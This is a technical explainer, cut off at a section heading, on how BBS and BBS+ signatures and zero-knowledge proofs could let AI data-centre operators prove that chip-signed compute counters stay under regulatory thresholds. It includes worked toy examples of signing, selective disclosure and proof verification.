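# BBS, BBS+ and related signatures for proving limits on chip-signed compute counters

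## Why a signed compute counter needs a privacy-preserving proof

BBS, BBS+ and Camenisch–Lysyanskaya signatures are digital signatures that let someone who holds a signed record prove to another person that the signature is valid and that the record meets some condition, without showing the signature or the record. Cryptographers designed them for anonymous credentials. For example, a person with a signed identity card could prove that she is over 18 without revealing her name, birthday or card number. BBS is named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, and BBS+ is an older variant of the version now being standardized.

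The same property might be useful for regulating AI. An AI accelerator (a chip that trains and runs large neural networks) could keep a compute counter of the arithmetic operations it has performed and sign the counter's value at the end of each reporting period. The company running the chips could then prove to the regulator that its total is below a legal limit without revealing anything else.

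Several rules and proposals already set thresholds for the amount of computation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Treaty proposals have the same gap, with higher stakes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as a quantity of compute above which a violation of an agreement becomes possible, and notes that negotiators can state it as a total or as a speed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include keeping total training compute under an agreed threshold among their goals. They suggest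 that data centres keep a registry of what their chips did and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A rule of the form "fewer than X operations" can at least be checked in principle, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, caution that someone still has to work out whether such a rule addresses the actual risk.

### From performance counters to secure meters

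Accelerators already count their operations. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, the Nvidia H100 has on-device counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Engineers use these performance counters to debug programs and find bottlenecks. Users can reset them, which is convenient for that work.

A regulator cannot rely on counters that the operator can falsify. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, state that a privileged host (the server software with full control of the chip) can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a classifier that read Nvidia's counters once a second distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but the paper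 states that this result holds only if the counters are trustworthy. It therefore calls for a tamper-resistant path from the counter to the monitoring software and a signature by a key rooted in hardware. Each message should also include a nonce (a fresh random number from the verifier), so that the operator cannot replay old, innocent data.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest list of what a better counter would need. It describes a "secure meter" that would count arithmetic operations, instructions, tensor-core use and data moved in memory and off the chip. The meter's values would be outside the user's control, and nobody could reset them except on defined occasions, such as the renewal of a licence. Totals that must survive a reboot should be stored in a monotonic counter, which can only go up and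 keeps its value without power.

That last requirement is hard to meet because flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, is slow to write and wears out, so the chip cannot save the counter after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving it perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for a final save when the power fails. Without the capacitor, a chip doing 4×10^14 operations a second could lose up to an hour's count, or 1.44×10^18 operations, at each power cut, and an operator who always cut the power just before a save would never add anything to the stored total.

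The signing step in their proposal is conventional. The chip generates a private key and a public key. The verifier receives the public key before any measurement, and the chip signs the meter's readings with the private key. A valid signature shows that the readings came from that chip, but not that the count was correct when the chip signed it.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a meter. Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the chips to be in use. He compares three architectures. One scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own usage allowance. Another, known as FlexHEG, puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure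 beside the accelerator. The third reuses the chip's existing performance counters. It is the cheapest, but he judges it the weakest against an adversary because the counters can be reached through firmware interfaces.

### The reading and the fleet

A reading is one signed record of a compute counter for one reporting period. To keep the later mathematics concrete, suppose that it has five fields:

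| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Chip identifier | a serial number unique to the chip |
| Reporting period | a number standing for one particular span of 28 days |
| Counter | 967,680,000 units of 10^12 operations |
| Firmware measurement | a hash (short digital fingerprint) of the software that controls the meter |
| Chip model | a code for the product type |

The counter value belongs to a chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, or 400 units a second, for all 2,419,200 seconds of the 28 days. For simplicity, each reading counts only the operations in its own period. A fleet of 10,000 such chips performs about 9.7×10^24 operations, or 9.7×10^12 units. The illustrative limit is 10^25 operations, or 10^13 units. The fleet stays narrowly under the limit, which it would cross about 22 hours after the period ends if it continued at the same speed.

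These magnitudes are realistic. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8×10^25 operations on 16,384 H100s, according to figures quoted in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). At the example's speed per chip, that run would take 67 days.

Counting in too small a unit would break the scheme. A 64-bit counter can hold values up to about 1.8×10^19, so if it counted single operations at this speed, it would overflow in about 13 hours. By the end of the 28 days it would have wrapped around 52 times and would show about 8.4×10^18, less than 1% of the true number, and the chip would still sign that value. In units of 10^12 operations, the same counter lasts for over a billion years. Rounding down drops less than one unit per chip, so the whole fleet drops less than 10^16 operations, a billionth of the limit. The larger unit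 also makes many range proofs smaller or faster, because it reduces the number of bits they must cover. One chip's reading fits in 30 bits and the fleet's total in 44.

The counter's total includes inference (running finished models for users), failed runs and everything else the chips did, whereas the EU threshold concerns the training of one model. A fleet total below 10^25 therefore shows that no single run on those chips in those 28 days exceeded that figure, but an operator with a lot of inference traffic could exceed it without training anything large. Checking a run that lasts several periods requires adding up the totals for those periods. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a finer method, in which each guarantee processor attaches a verifiable "receipt" to intermediate results, such as gradients and pieces of the model's weights, recording how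 much computation went into them. An auditor can trace the receipts back to the random starting point and add them up to find the compute behind one set of weights, though this requires detailed bookkeeping to avoid counting the same work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processors need confidential and authenticated links with each other to enforce guarantees about work spread over many accelerators.

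### What an ordinary signature gives away

Suppose the chips sign their readings with an ordinary scheme such as ECDSA. Each chip hashes the whole record and signs the hash. To check the signature, the verifier has to recompute the hash, which requires every field exactly as the chip signed it. If the operator blanks out the counter, the check fails. So a regulator who only wants to know whether the limit was exceeded receives 10,000 chip identifiers and 10,000 exact counts every month.

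Operators have reason to object to a series of such readings, because it would show how many chips are working, how well the company uses them and roughly when a large run started and stopped. O'Gara and colleagues discuss the fear that reports to a government agency could leak trade secrets, and note that government and military users would be even more sensitive. They also worry that leaks, or just the expectation of leaks, could make developers race harder. They recommend that mechanisms disclose only narrowly specified data. They cite the Clipper chip as a precedent. It was part of a 1990s US government scheme for telephone encryption with a built-in back door, which never came into wide use, partly because of privacy objections.

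Instead of using cryptography, the operator could simply show the readings to an auditor whom both sides trust. This is cheaper and may be good enough within one country, but it is hard to say whom two rival states would both trust.

The chip could not do the comparison itself and sign a yes or a no, because the limit applies to the fleet's total and each chip has only its own count. Dividing the limit equally would allow each chip 10^9 units. An operator who ran half the fleet at 5×10^14 operations a second and left the other half idle would then fail on 5,000 chips, even though the total of 6×10^24 operations was under the limit.

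A third option is to let a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that protects programs and data even from the machine's owner, add up the readings and sign the result. O'Gara and colleagues list networks of such environments across many GPUs as a topic for research. However, Monfared and colleagues cite a series of practical attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions. With a mathematical proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust whatever adds up the readings, but still has to trust the meters and the chips' signing keys.

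### Chip, operator and verifier as issuer, holder and verifier

An anonymous credential involves an issuer who signs it, a holder who keeps it and proves statements about it, and a verifier who checks the proofs. For a compute counter, the issuer, or signer, is the chip or a security processor acting for it. The holder, or prover, is the operator, and the verifier is a regulator, treaty inspectorate or customer.

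The chip does not have to produce the proof. *Authentication, Authorization, and Selective Disclosure for IoT data sharing* (2022) explains that anyone who has a BBS+ signature and the signed messages can make one. To check it, the verifier needs only the signer's public key and the messages the prover chooses to reveal. The accelerator therefore signs once per period, and an ordinary server does the heavier computation of generating the proof afterwards. In the example, the operator would reveal the reporting period, the firmware measurement and perhaps the chip model, and hide the counter and the chip identifier.

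The differences between a chip and a passport office matter more than the resemblance. The chip sits in the operator's data centre, so the holder can physically attack the issuer. A credential system usually has one issuer and very many holders, while here 10,000 issuers serve a single holder. If every chip has its own public key, the key needed to check a proof identifies the chip, even when the operator hides the identifier field. Someone, presumably the manufacturer, also has to vouch that each key belongs to a genuine metered chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a registry of public keys for this.

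### Hiding a number and still adding it

The signatures work on scalars, which are integers modulo a large prime p, so a count returns to 0 after p − 1. In the curves commonly used for BBS, p has about 255 bits, so a 44-bit total is far too small to wrap around. Each field of the reading becomes one scalar. A serial number can be hashed, but the counter must be encoded as the plain integer because hashing would destroy the arithmetic that the proof depends on.

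An elliptic-curve group is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding m copies of a fixed point G gives a point written mG, which computers can calculate quickly even when m is enormous. Finding m from G and mG is called the discrete logarithm problem. Nobody knows a practical way to solve it on an ordinary computer for well-chosen curves and large random m.

The point mG alone would be a poor hiding place for a counter reading. There are only about a billion plausible values, and a computer could try them all. A Pedersen commitment solves this with a second fixed point H and a fresh random scalar s:

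C = mG + sH

For any value of m, exactly one s gives the same C, so C alone carries no information about m. The operator still cannot open C as a different value later, because that would require knowing the discrete logarithm of H with respect to G, and the system's designers choose the two points so that nobody knows it.

Commitments also add. If C₁ hides m₁ with the random scalar s₁, and C₂ hides m₂ with s₂, then

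C₁ + C₂ = (m₁ + m₂)G + (s₁ + s₂)H

which is a commitment to the sum. A verifier who holds 10,000 commitments can therefore compute a commitment to the fleet's total without seeing a single reading. *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (2010) built on the same property for electricity meters, where the household wants to prove its bill without revealing when it boils the kettle. It is the closest older parallel to the compute counter.

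So far, the verifier has no reason to believe that the commitments hold the numbers the chips signed, or that the sum is below 10^13.

### Proving without showing

A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) defines it as a proof that certifies that a precisely stated relation holds, under the security assumptions of the proof system, while hiding the inputs the prover wants to keep private. The Schnorr proof, the oldest building block for the proofs used with BBS, is small enough to do by hand.

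The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after 11 steps, so exponents count modulo 11. Multiplying these numbers corresponds to adding points on a curve, and 2^x corresponds to xG. The prover's secret is x = 7, and the public value is y = 2^7 = 13 (128 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23). The prover wants to show that she knows x.

1. Commit: she picks a random k, say 5, and sends T = 2^5 = 9.
2. Challenge: the verifier picks a random c, say 3.
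3. Respond: she sends z = k − cx = 5 − 21 = −16, which is 6 modulo 11.

The verifier checks that 2^z · y^c equals T modulo 23. Here, modulo 23, 2^6 is 18 and 13^3 is 12. Their product is 216, which leaves a remainder of 9. This equals T, so the check succeeds.

The proof is convincing because a prover who can answer two different challenges for the same T effectively knows the secret. Suppose she could also answer c = 5, with 5 − 35 = −30, or 3 modulo 11. From the two answers anybody can compute x = (6 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 3/2, which is 7 modulo 11. A prover who does not know x can prepare for only one challenge, so she succeeds one time in 11 in the toy group, and her chance is negligible with a 255-bit prime. The same calculation shows why a prover must never use the same k twice.

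The verifier, for his part, learns nothing about x. He could have written the whole exchange himself: pick c = 3 and z = 6 first, then compute T = 18 × 12 = 9. Such a transcript looks exactly like a real one, and he made it without the secret. (The argument assumes that he picks his challenge at random.)

Proofs with these three moves are called sigma protocols, and they extend easily to several secrets. For example, to prove knowledge of both m and s in a Pedersen commitment, the prover uses two random numbers and sends two responses.

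A regulator does not want to exchange live messages with the prover for every reading. The usual solution is the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which the prover computes the challenge as a hash of the public values and T. *SpexPay* (2026), a payment system for shared radio spectrum, writes this challenge as c = H(g, y, t). The prover cannot choose T to suit the challenge, because any change in T produces an unpredictable new challenge. The proof becomes a short file that anyone can check later. If the hash also covers the reporting period and a nonce from the verifier, the operator cannot pass off an old proof as a new one.

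The last ingredient is the pairing, which lets a verifier check a multiplication of numbers that he cannot see. Adding hidden numbers is easy, as the commitments showed, but multiplying them is not: from aG and bG nobody knows how to compute abG. A pairing e takes one point from each of two related groups and gives an element of a third, so that

e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab)

A verifier who receives the points 3P, 4Q and 12P can check that the third multiplier is the product of the first two, without working out any of them, by testing whether the pairings e(3P, 4Q) and e(12P, Q) are equal. Checking a BBS signature means testing an equation of this kind, with the signer's secret key as one of the hidden factors. *VeilFL* (2026), a scheme for anonymous participants in federated learning (many parties training one model on their separate data), checks a BBS credential on two scalars by comparing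 two pairings.

### Has anyone built this for accelerators?

No published design appears to sign an accelerator's counter with BBS, BBS+, Camenisch–Lysyanskaya or a similar signature, based on searches of the research literature and the web. An obscure cryptography paper or code repository could contain one. The parts of such a design exist separately in related work.

The nearest system for private GPU counters is *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025). GPUs whose owners opt in encrypt histograms of their performance-counter data with the Paillier scheme, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The chip designer decrypts only the sums. *Penrose* reports an average slowdown of 0.045% in a simulation of 100,000 GPUs. The designer learns the aggregate figures, however, while the operator in the fleet example wants to reveal only how the total compares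 with a limit. An operator close to a legal limit also has an obvious reason to lie, unlike the volunteers in *Penrose*, who have little.

BBS-style signatures on numbers that measure usage also exist, but with a different issuer. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, lets a web service issue credits that a client spends bit by bit without the service being able to link the transactions. The service both issues and verifies the credits. *SpexPay* uses BBS+ in its pay-as-you-go system for spectrum. Both are evidence that the cryptography can handle metered quantities, but neither has to deal with a signer held by the party it measures, as a compute counter does.

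Most proposals from AI governance rely on evidence other than chip-signed counters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the training computation itself in zero knowledge, using devices that observe traffic between servers and cryptographic commitments to intermediate results. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They avoid chip-signed evidence because they expect verification-grade custom chips to take six to ten years and because only a few vendors control the silicon. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also uses network taps as its default source of evidence. It proposes evaluating that evidence in air-gapped rooms, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option if they mature. The proposal closest in intent to proving limits on signed counters is probably *Governing the Hardware Substrate*, a short forum post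 that proposes zero-knowledge reports of aggregate operations from trusted execution environments, but it names no signature scheme and gives no protocol.

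## How BBS and BBS+ sign a record and prove it without showing it

BBS gives each field of a record its own term in a sum of elliptic-curve points. The operator can then reveal some fields and prove in zero knowledge that it knows the others, whereas checking an ordinary signature requires the whole record.

The current specification is a draft by Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2026), *The BBS Signature Scheme*. They write the scalar after the point it multiplies, so H·m here means the same as mH above. They call the pairing h because e already names part of the signature.

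### Keys and fixed points

The pairing's two groups, G1 and G2, have the same prime order p. Signatures and proofs use points in G1, and public keys are points in G2, where arithmetic is slower.

The chip's secret key SK is a random scalar between 1 and p − 1. Its public key is W = SK·BP2, where BP2 is a fixed, public point of G2. Looker and colleagues recommend that the signer derive SK by hashing at least 32 bytes of secret random material. The signer can then store either the key or the material.

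Everyone also shares a list of fixed points in G1: P1, Q1 and one point Hᵢ for each field. For the five-field reading, H1 to H5 correspond to the chip identifier, the reporting period, the counter, the firmware measurement and the chip model, always in that order. Anyone can recompute these points by hashing public strings onto the curve, so nobody can choose them.

A known relation between two of the points would break the scheme. Suppose the operator knew that H3 = H1·5. It could lower the counter m3 by 1,000 and raise the chip identifier m1 by 5,000 without changing the sum H1·m1 + H3·m3. The chip's signature would then be valid for a reading that the chip never signed.

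### Signing a reading

The chip signs the fields m1 to m5 in four steps:

1. It hashes its public key, the number of fields, the fixed points, an identifier for the procedure and an optional header into one scalar, the domain.
2. It hashes SK, the five fields and the domain into a scalar e.
3. It computes B = P1 + Q1·domain + H1·m1 + H2·m2 + H3·m3 + H4·m4 + H5·m5.
4. It computes A = B·1/(SK + e), where the division is modulo p.

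The signature is the pair (A, e). Anyone with the record can compute B, but only someone who knows SK can do the division in the last step.

To check the signature, the verifier needs to know whether A·(SK + e) = B, and he has W instead of SK. The pairing lets him test the same thing:

h(A, W) · h(A·e − B, BP2) = 1

The first factor contributes A·SK to the exponent, and the second contributes A·e − B. These sum to zero exactly when the signature is valid. The check can also be written as h(A, W + BP2·e) = h(B, BP2), which is easier to remember.

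In academic versions of BBS, the signer picks e at random. The draft by Looker and colleagues computes e with a hash instead, partly to protect signers whose random numbers are poor. A chip that follows the draft needs good randomness once, to generate its key, but not when it signs.

The scalar e still has to be different for every record. Tessaro and Zhu (2023), in *Revisiting BBS Signatures*, point out that averaging two signatures with the same e gives a valid signature on the average of the two messages. An operator could use the same algebra to extrapolate. Suppose a chip signed 967,680,000 units for period 1 and 500,000,000 units for period 2, with the same e, the same header and the period encoded as a plain number. Then 2A₂ − A₁, together with e, is a valid signature on a reading of 32,320,000 units for period 3. With a sound hash and a 255-bit prime, two records will not share an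 e by accident.

The draft's standard interface hashes every field to a scalar before signing, which would make the counter useless for a range proof. The draft also allows an application to sign some fields directly as scalars, as long as everyone knows which ones, for example from their position in the record. A compute counter would need a variant of the standard interface that does this. Looker and colleagues want a peer-reviewed security analysis for any new variant, and they advise applications against inventing private ones.

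### A toy signature

To make the arithmetic easy to follow, this example replaces every point with its discrete logarithm, an integer modulo a small prime, here 101. The pairing of two points becomes the product of their logarithms. This toy version is insecure because anyone can read SK from W.

This example uses BP2 = 1 and SK = 7, so W = 7. The record has two fields, a period m1 = 6 and a counter m2 = 9. The fixed points are P1 = 2, Q1 = 3, H1 = 5 and H2 = 8. The values domain = 4 and e = 10 stand in for real hashes.

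The chip computes B = 2 + 3·4 + 5·6 + 8·9 = 116, which is 15 modulo 101. Then SK + e = 17, and the inverse of 17 is 6, because 17·6 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101. So A = 15·6 = 90, and the signature is (90, 10).

The verifier computes 90·(7 + 10) = 1530, which is 15 modulo 101 and equals B. If the operator claims a counter of 8, the verifier gets B = 7 and rejects the signature.

### What BBS+ added, and why it went away again

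In 2004, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham published a group signature scheme, which lets any member of a group sign anonymously on the group's behalf. The signature now called BBS was implicit in that scheme. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya described it the same year as a standalone signature for anonymous credentials, but did not prove it secure.

Au, Susilo and Mu provided a proof in 2006 for a modified scheme, BBS+. Their signer picks an extra random scalar s for every signature and gives it a fixed point H0 of its own:

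A = (P1 + H0·s + H1·m1 + … + H5·m5) · 1/(SK + e)

The signature is now (A, e, s). In 2016, Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann adapted the security proof to the faster kind of pairing, which combines elements from two different groups. The current method of proving possession of a signature is based on theirs.

Nobody knew of an attack on the version without s, and some systems had already used it, relying on security proofs that turned out to be wrong. Tessaro and Zhu finally gave a correct proof. The BBS+ proof adjusts s to fit the message, and they found a way to adjust e instead. Chairattana-Apirom and Tessaro (2025) note in *On the Concrete Security of BBS/BBS+ Signatures* that Tessaro and Zhu's proof assumes q-SDH, as do the 2006 and 2016 proofs.

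After that there was little reason to keep s. BBS+ is BBS with a random number in the first field, so anyone who wants the extra scalar can still add it. Without s, each signature is 32 bytes shorter and the signer generates one fewer random number. Version 03 of the draft dropped it in July 2023. *Tight Security for BBS Signatures* (Chairattana-Apirom, Hofheinz and Tessaro, 2025) reports that BBS+ still has a theoretical advantage, a tighter security proof.

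The name "BBS" is sometimes used for BBS+. October 2023 slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, still use "BBS" for the scheme "more formally known as BBS+" (NIST, 2023). In older libraries and papers, "BBS" may well refer to the three-part BBS+ signature.

### Why the operator cannot just show the signature

Selective disclosure means showing some of the signed fields while proving that the signature covers both the shown and the hidden fields. In the running example, the operator hides only the chip identifier and the counter.

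*On Cryptographic Mechanisms for the Selective Disclosure of Verifiable Credentials* (Flamini, Sciarretta and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method that uses ordinary signatures. The issuer combines each field with a random salt, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The holder later reveals only the fields she chooses, along with their salts. The standard for mobile driving licences works this way. But the holder has to show the same signature every time, so verifiers can link her presentations. Hashing also makes it awkward to prove that a counter is within a limit, because the holder must either reveal the counter or give a proof about the hash function.

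With BBS, the operator has to keep the signature secret. A is unique to one reading, so showing it would identify that reading like a serial number. A regulator who had (A, e) and knew the other four fields could also find the counter by trying the roughly one billion plausible values until the pairing check succeeded. The operator must therefore prove to the regulator that it has a valid signature without showing A, e or B.

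### The proof, step by step

The operator first disguises the signature. It picks two random non-zero scalars, r1 and r2, and computes

D = B·r2

Abar = A·(r1·r2)

Bbar = D·r1 − Abar·e

It sends all three points to the verifier. Since B = A·(SK + e), the point D·r1 equals Abar·(SK + e). Subtracting Abar·e leaves Bbar = Abar·SK. The verifier can test this with the public key:

h(Abar, W) = h(Bbar, BP2)

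This check alone proves very little. Anyone who has ever seen one signature from the chip can produce any number of such pairs, because A·SK is just B − A·e. The operator also has to show that Abar and Bbar belong to the reading with the revealed fields. It does this by proving that it knows secret scalars that satisfy two equations, where r3 stands for 1/r2:

Bbar = D·r1 − Abar·e

P1 + Q1·domain + H2·m2 + H4·m4 + H5·m5 = D·r3 − H1·m1 − H3·m3

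The verifier knows the three revealed fields and every point in these equations, but not r1, e, r3, m1 or m3. The second equation is the definition of B with the hidden terms moved to the other side, since D·r3 = B.

The operator proves both equations with one sigma protocol, which extends the Schnorr proof described earlier. Let k(x) be a fresh random mask for the secret x, and let z(x) be the response for x.

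1. Commit: the operator computes T1 = Abar·k(e) + D·k(r1) and T2 = D·k(r3) + H1·k(m1) + H3·k(m3).
2. Challenge: it hashes the revealed fields and their positions, the points Abar, Bbar, D, T1 and T2, the domain and a presentation header into a scalar c.
3. Respond: it computes z(e) = k(e) + e·c, z(r1) = k(r1) − r1·c and z(r3) = k(r3) − r3·c. For each hidden field it computes z(mᵢ) = k(mᵢ) + mᵢ·c.

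The finished proof consists of Abar, Bbar, D, the responses and c. It leaves out T1 and T2 because the verifier can work them out:

T1 = Bbar·c + Abar·z(e) + D·z(r1)

T2 = (P1 + Q1·domain + H2·m2 + H4·m4 + H5·m5)·c + D·z(r3) + H1·z(m1) + H3·z(m3)

If the two equations hold, the terms with c cancel and the original T1 and T2 remain. The verifier recomputes the hash, compares the result with c, and then does the pairing check.

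This example reuses the toy signature, revealing the period 6 and hiding the counter 9. The operator picks r1 = 3 and r2 = 4, so r3 = 76, the inverse of r2 modulo 101 (4·76 = 304 ≡ 1). Its masks are k(e) = 11, k(r1) = 20, k(r3) = 5 and k(m2) = 30, and we suppose the hash gives c = 6.

| Value | Calculation | Modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 15·4 | 60 |
| Abar | 90·3·4 | 70 |
| Bbar | 60·3 − 70·10 | 86 |
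| T1 | 70·11 + 60·20 | 51 |
| T2 | 60·5 + 8·30 | 35 |
| z(e) | 11 + 10·6 | 71 |
| z(r1) | 20 − 3·6 | 2 |
| z(r3) | 5 − 76·6 | 54 |
| z(m2) | 30 + 9·6 | 84 |

The verifier computes the known part of B, which is 2 + 12 + 30 = 44. He then computes T1 = 86·6 + 70·71 + 60·2 = 5606 ≡ 51 (mod 101) and T2 = 44·6 + 60·54 + 8·84 = 4176 ≡ 35 (mod 101). Both match the operator's values, so the hash will match too. For the pairing check, he computes 70·7 = 490 ≡ 86 (mod 101), which equals Bbar.

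### Why a valid proof implies a real signature

A prover who can answer two different challenges for the same T1 and T2 effectively knows the secret scalars, for the same reason as in the Schnorr proof. So the verifier can accept that the prover knows r1, e, r3 and the hidden fields, and that both equations hold.

The pairing check tells him that Bbar = Abar·SK. Putting this into the first equation gives Abar·(SK + e) = D·r1. The second equation tells him that D·r3 is a correctly formed B, with the revealed fields in their places. Now define A as Abar·r3/r1. Multiplying by SK + e gives

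A·(SK + e) = D·r1·r3/r1 = D·r3 = B

This is the condition for a valid signature (A, e) on the record. The prover knows every number needed to compute A, so she has a signature, though the verifier never sees it. In the toy example, 70·76/3 is 90 modulo 101, which is the A the chip produced.

The argument divides by r1, so r1 must not be zero. If it were, Abar·(SK + e) would be zero, and as long as Abar is not zero, this means e = −SK and the prover knows the chip's secret key. Looker and colleagues therefore require the verifier to reject any proof in which Abar is the zero point of the curve. Without that test, a cheat could make up a record, compute its B, and send D = B with Abar and Bbar both zero. The pairing check would succeed for every public key, and the verifier would accept the proof.

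The other awkward case is r3 = 0, where B would be zero. To cause this, a cheat would have to find field values that make the fixed points cancel out, which would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem.

### Why it reveals nothing about the hidden fields

Suppose the counter in the toy example had been 50 instead of 9. B would have been 40, and the chip's signature with the same e would have been (38, 10). If the operator had happened to pick r2 = 52, k(r3) = 58 and k(m2) = 87, and the same values as before for everything else, it would have sent exactly the same proof. All these random choices are equally likely, so the verifier cannot tell 9 from 50.

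The verifier in the toy version can see every discrete logarithm and the secret key, but he still can't recover the hidden counter. The same holds for the real scheme. A quantum computer that could calculate discrete logarithms would be able to forge a chip's signatures, but it could not recover a hidden counter from an old proof. Looker and colleagues call this everlasting privacy. It would presumably appeal to an operator worried about a regulator's archive leaking in twenty years. The regulator would have to stop accepting BBS signatures once a quantum computer could forge them.

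As in the Schnorr proof, the secrecy depends on fresh masks, because two proofs about one reading with the same k(m3) would reveal the counter. Looker and colleagues also warn that malicious software could manipulate the random numbers so that the proofs carry stolen data out of a guarded network. This risk matters for an AI developer that lets almost nothing leave its data centre except compliance proofs. They recommend generating all the randomness from a single random seed, which limits how many bits an attacker can influence.

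### Sizes

The draft uses the elliptic curve BLS12-381, on which a point in G1 takes 48 bytes and a scalar takes 32. The signature (A, e) therefore takes 80 bytes, however many fields it covers.

A proof contains three points, Abar, Bbar and D, which take 144 bytes, and four scalars, z(e), z(r1), z(r3) and c, which take another 128. Each hidden field adds a 32-byte response, so a proof with U hidden fields takes 272 + 32U bytes. The reading has two hidden fields, so its proof takes 336 bytes, not counting the revealed fields. The counter has only 30 bits, but its response still takes 32 bytes because it is a full-sized scalar. Proofs for 10,000 chips take 3.36 megabytes per reporting period.

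Shorter proofs exist. Tessaro and Zhu designed one with only two points and three scalars besides the hidden fields:

| Scheme | Signature (bytes) | Proof (bytes) | Proof with two hidden fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBS+ with the 2016 proof | 112 | 304 + 32U | 368 |
| BBS with Tessaro and Zhu's short proof | 80 | 192 + 32U | 256 |
| BBS in the current draft | 80 | 272 + 32U | 336 |

Version 03 of the draft adopted a modified form of the short proof, but version 05 went back to three points because the short proof relies on an unusual assumption. When some fields are hidden, the short proof is convincing only if nobody can compute a kind of partial signature that covers a sum of hidden-field terms but not P1 or the revealed fields. Tessaro and Zhu think this assumption is reasonable. The longer proof, which Kalos proposed, seems worth the extra 80 bytes because it needs only the standard assumption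 that nobody can find a relation between the fixed points.

The 336-byte base proof hides the counter value, m3, so the regulator learns only that the chip signed some number for that period. To prove a limit, the operator has to add a Pedersen commitment to m3, a proof that the commitment contains the signed value, and a range proof.

### The header and the presentation header

The signer chooses the header, which becomes part of the domain, and the prover must reveal the header in every proof. The header suits information that is the same for all readings, such as the format version and the unit of 10^12 operations. If the unit is in the header, an operator cannot later claim that the chip was counting in another unit. A chip identifier must not go there, because the operator could never hide it. Looker and colleagues require headers to be the same for many provers. They also recommend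 that all records have the same number of fields in the same order, since every proof reveals the number of signed fields and the positions of the disclosed ones.

The prover chooses the presentation header when making a proof, without involving the chip. The header is used only in the hash that produces the challenge c. For example, the operator could include the regulator's name and a date, so that nobody can present the proof to a different regulator as if it had been made for them.

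Its most important use is to stop replays. The verifier sends the operator a nonce, and the operator includes it in the presentation header when making the proof. If somebody submits an old proof, the verifier hashes it with the new nonce, gets a different challenge and rejects it. Replacing the old c with the new one doesn't help, because the old responses don't match the new challenge and computing new ones requires the secret scalars.

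This stops a company from reusing a copy of someone else's honest proof. It does not stop an operator from making a fresh proof from an old reading, because the operator still has the signature and the fields. The signed reporting period rules out readings from earlier months, but within one month the privacy of BBS can hide reuse from the regulator. If all 10,000 chips shared one signing key and the operator hid their identifiers, the operator could make 10,000 fresh proofs from one idle chip's reading, each with a valid nonce, and report that the whole fleet did nothing all month.

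## Proving that a hidden counter lies below a limit

To prove that a signed counter is below 10^13, the operator needs a signature on the number itself, but the standard interface of the BBS draft signs a hash of it. Hashing does not preserve numerical order, so the larger of two counters may get the smaller scalar. To prove a limit from such a signature, the operator would have to run the hash function inside a general-purpose proof, work that BBS could otherwise avoid.

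### Signing the counter as an integer

Bormann (2026), in *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs*, proposes a credential format in which every field has a true-or-false flag called "scalar". If the flag is false, the signer hashes the field as usual. If it is true, the field must be a whole number from 0 to p − 1, and the signer signs that number directly. For the reading, the flags could look like this (the drafts count positions from 0):

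| Field | Position | Scalar flag | What the chip signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | 0 | false | a hash |
| Reporting period | 1 | true | the number itself |
| Counter | 2 | true | the number itself |
| Firmware measurement | 3 | false | a hash |
| Chip model | 4 | false | a hash |

The list of positions and flags goes into the signed header, like the counter's unit, so the operator cannot reinterpret a field afterwards.

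The signer has to choose the flags well, because nobody can change them after the record is signed. Bormann's sample identity credential stores its expiry time as an integer, so the holder can prove that it has not expired without showing the date. But the sample stores the birth date as hashed text, which a range proof can't use to prove age, so the issuer has to sign separate yes-or-no fields for being over 18, over 21 and over 65.

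Nobody seems to have analysed the security of this shortcut yet. The section of Bormann's draft on bypassing the hash contains only a reminder to check what attack scenarios exist, if any. Skipping the hash should not make signatures easier to forge, because the core BBS operations take scalars as input and Tessaro and Zhu's security proof covers signatures on any list of scalars, wherever they come from.

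Confusing the two kinds of field is a more plausible problem. Looker and colleagues require different inputs to give different scalars. A field that accepted both text and integers would break this rule, because the text "x" and the integer equal to the hash of "x" would have the same signature. A fixed flag for each position avoids the ambiguity. The counter is also protected because the hash of a piece of text has only about a 1 in 2^191 chance of fitting into 64 bits. This argument is informal, however, and does not replace the peer-reviewed analysis that the BBS draft calls for.

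### A commitment that must hold the signed value

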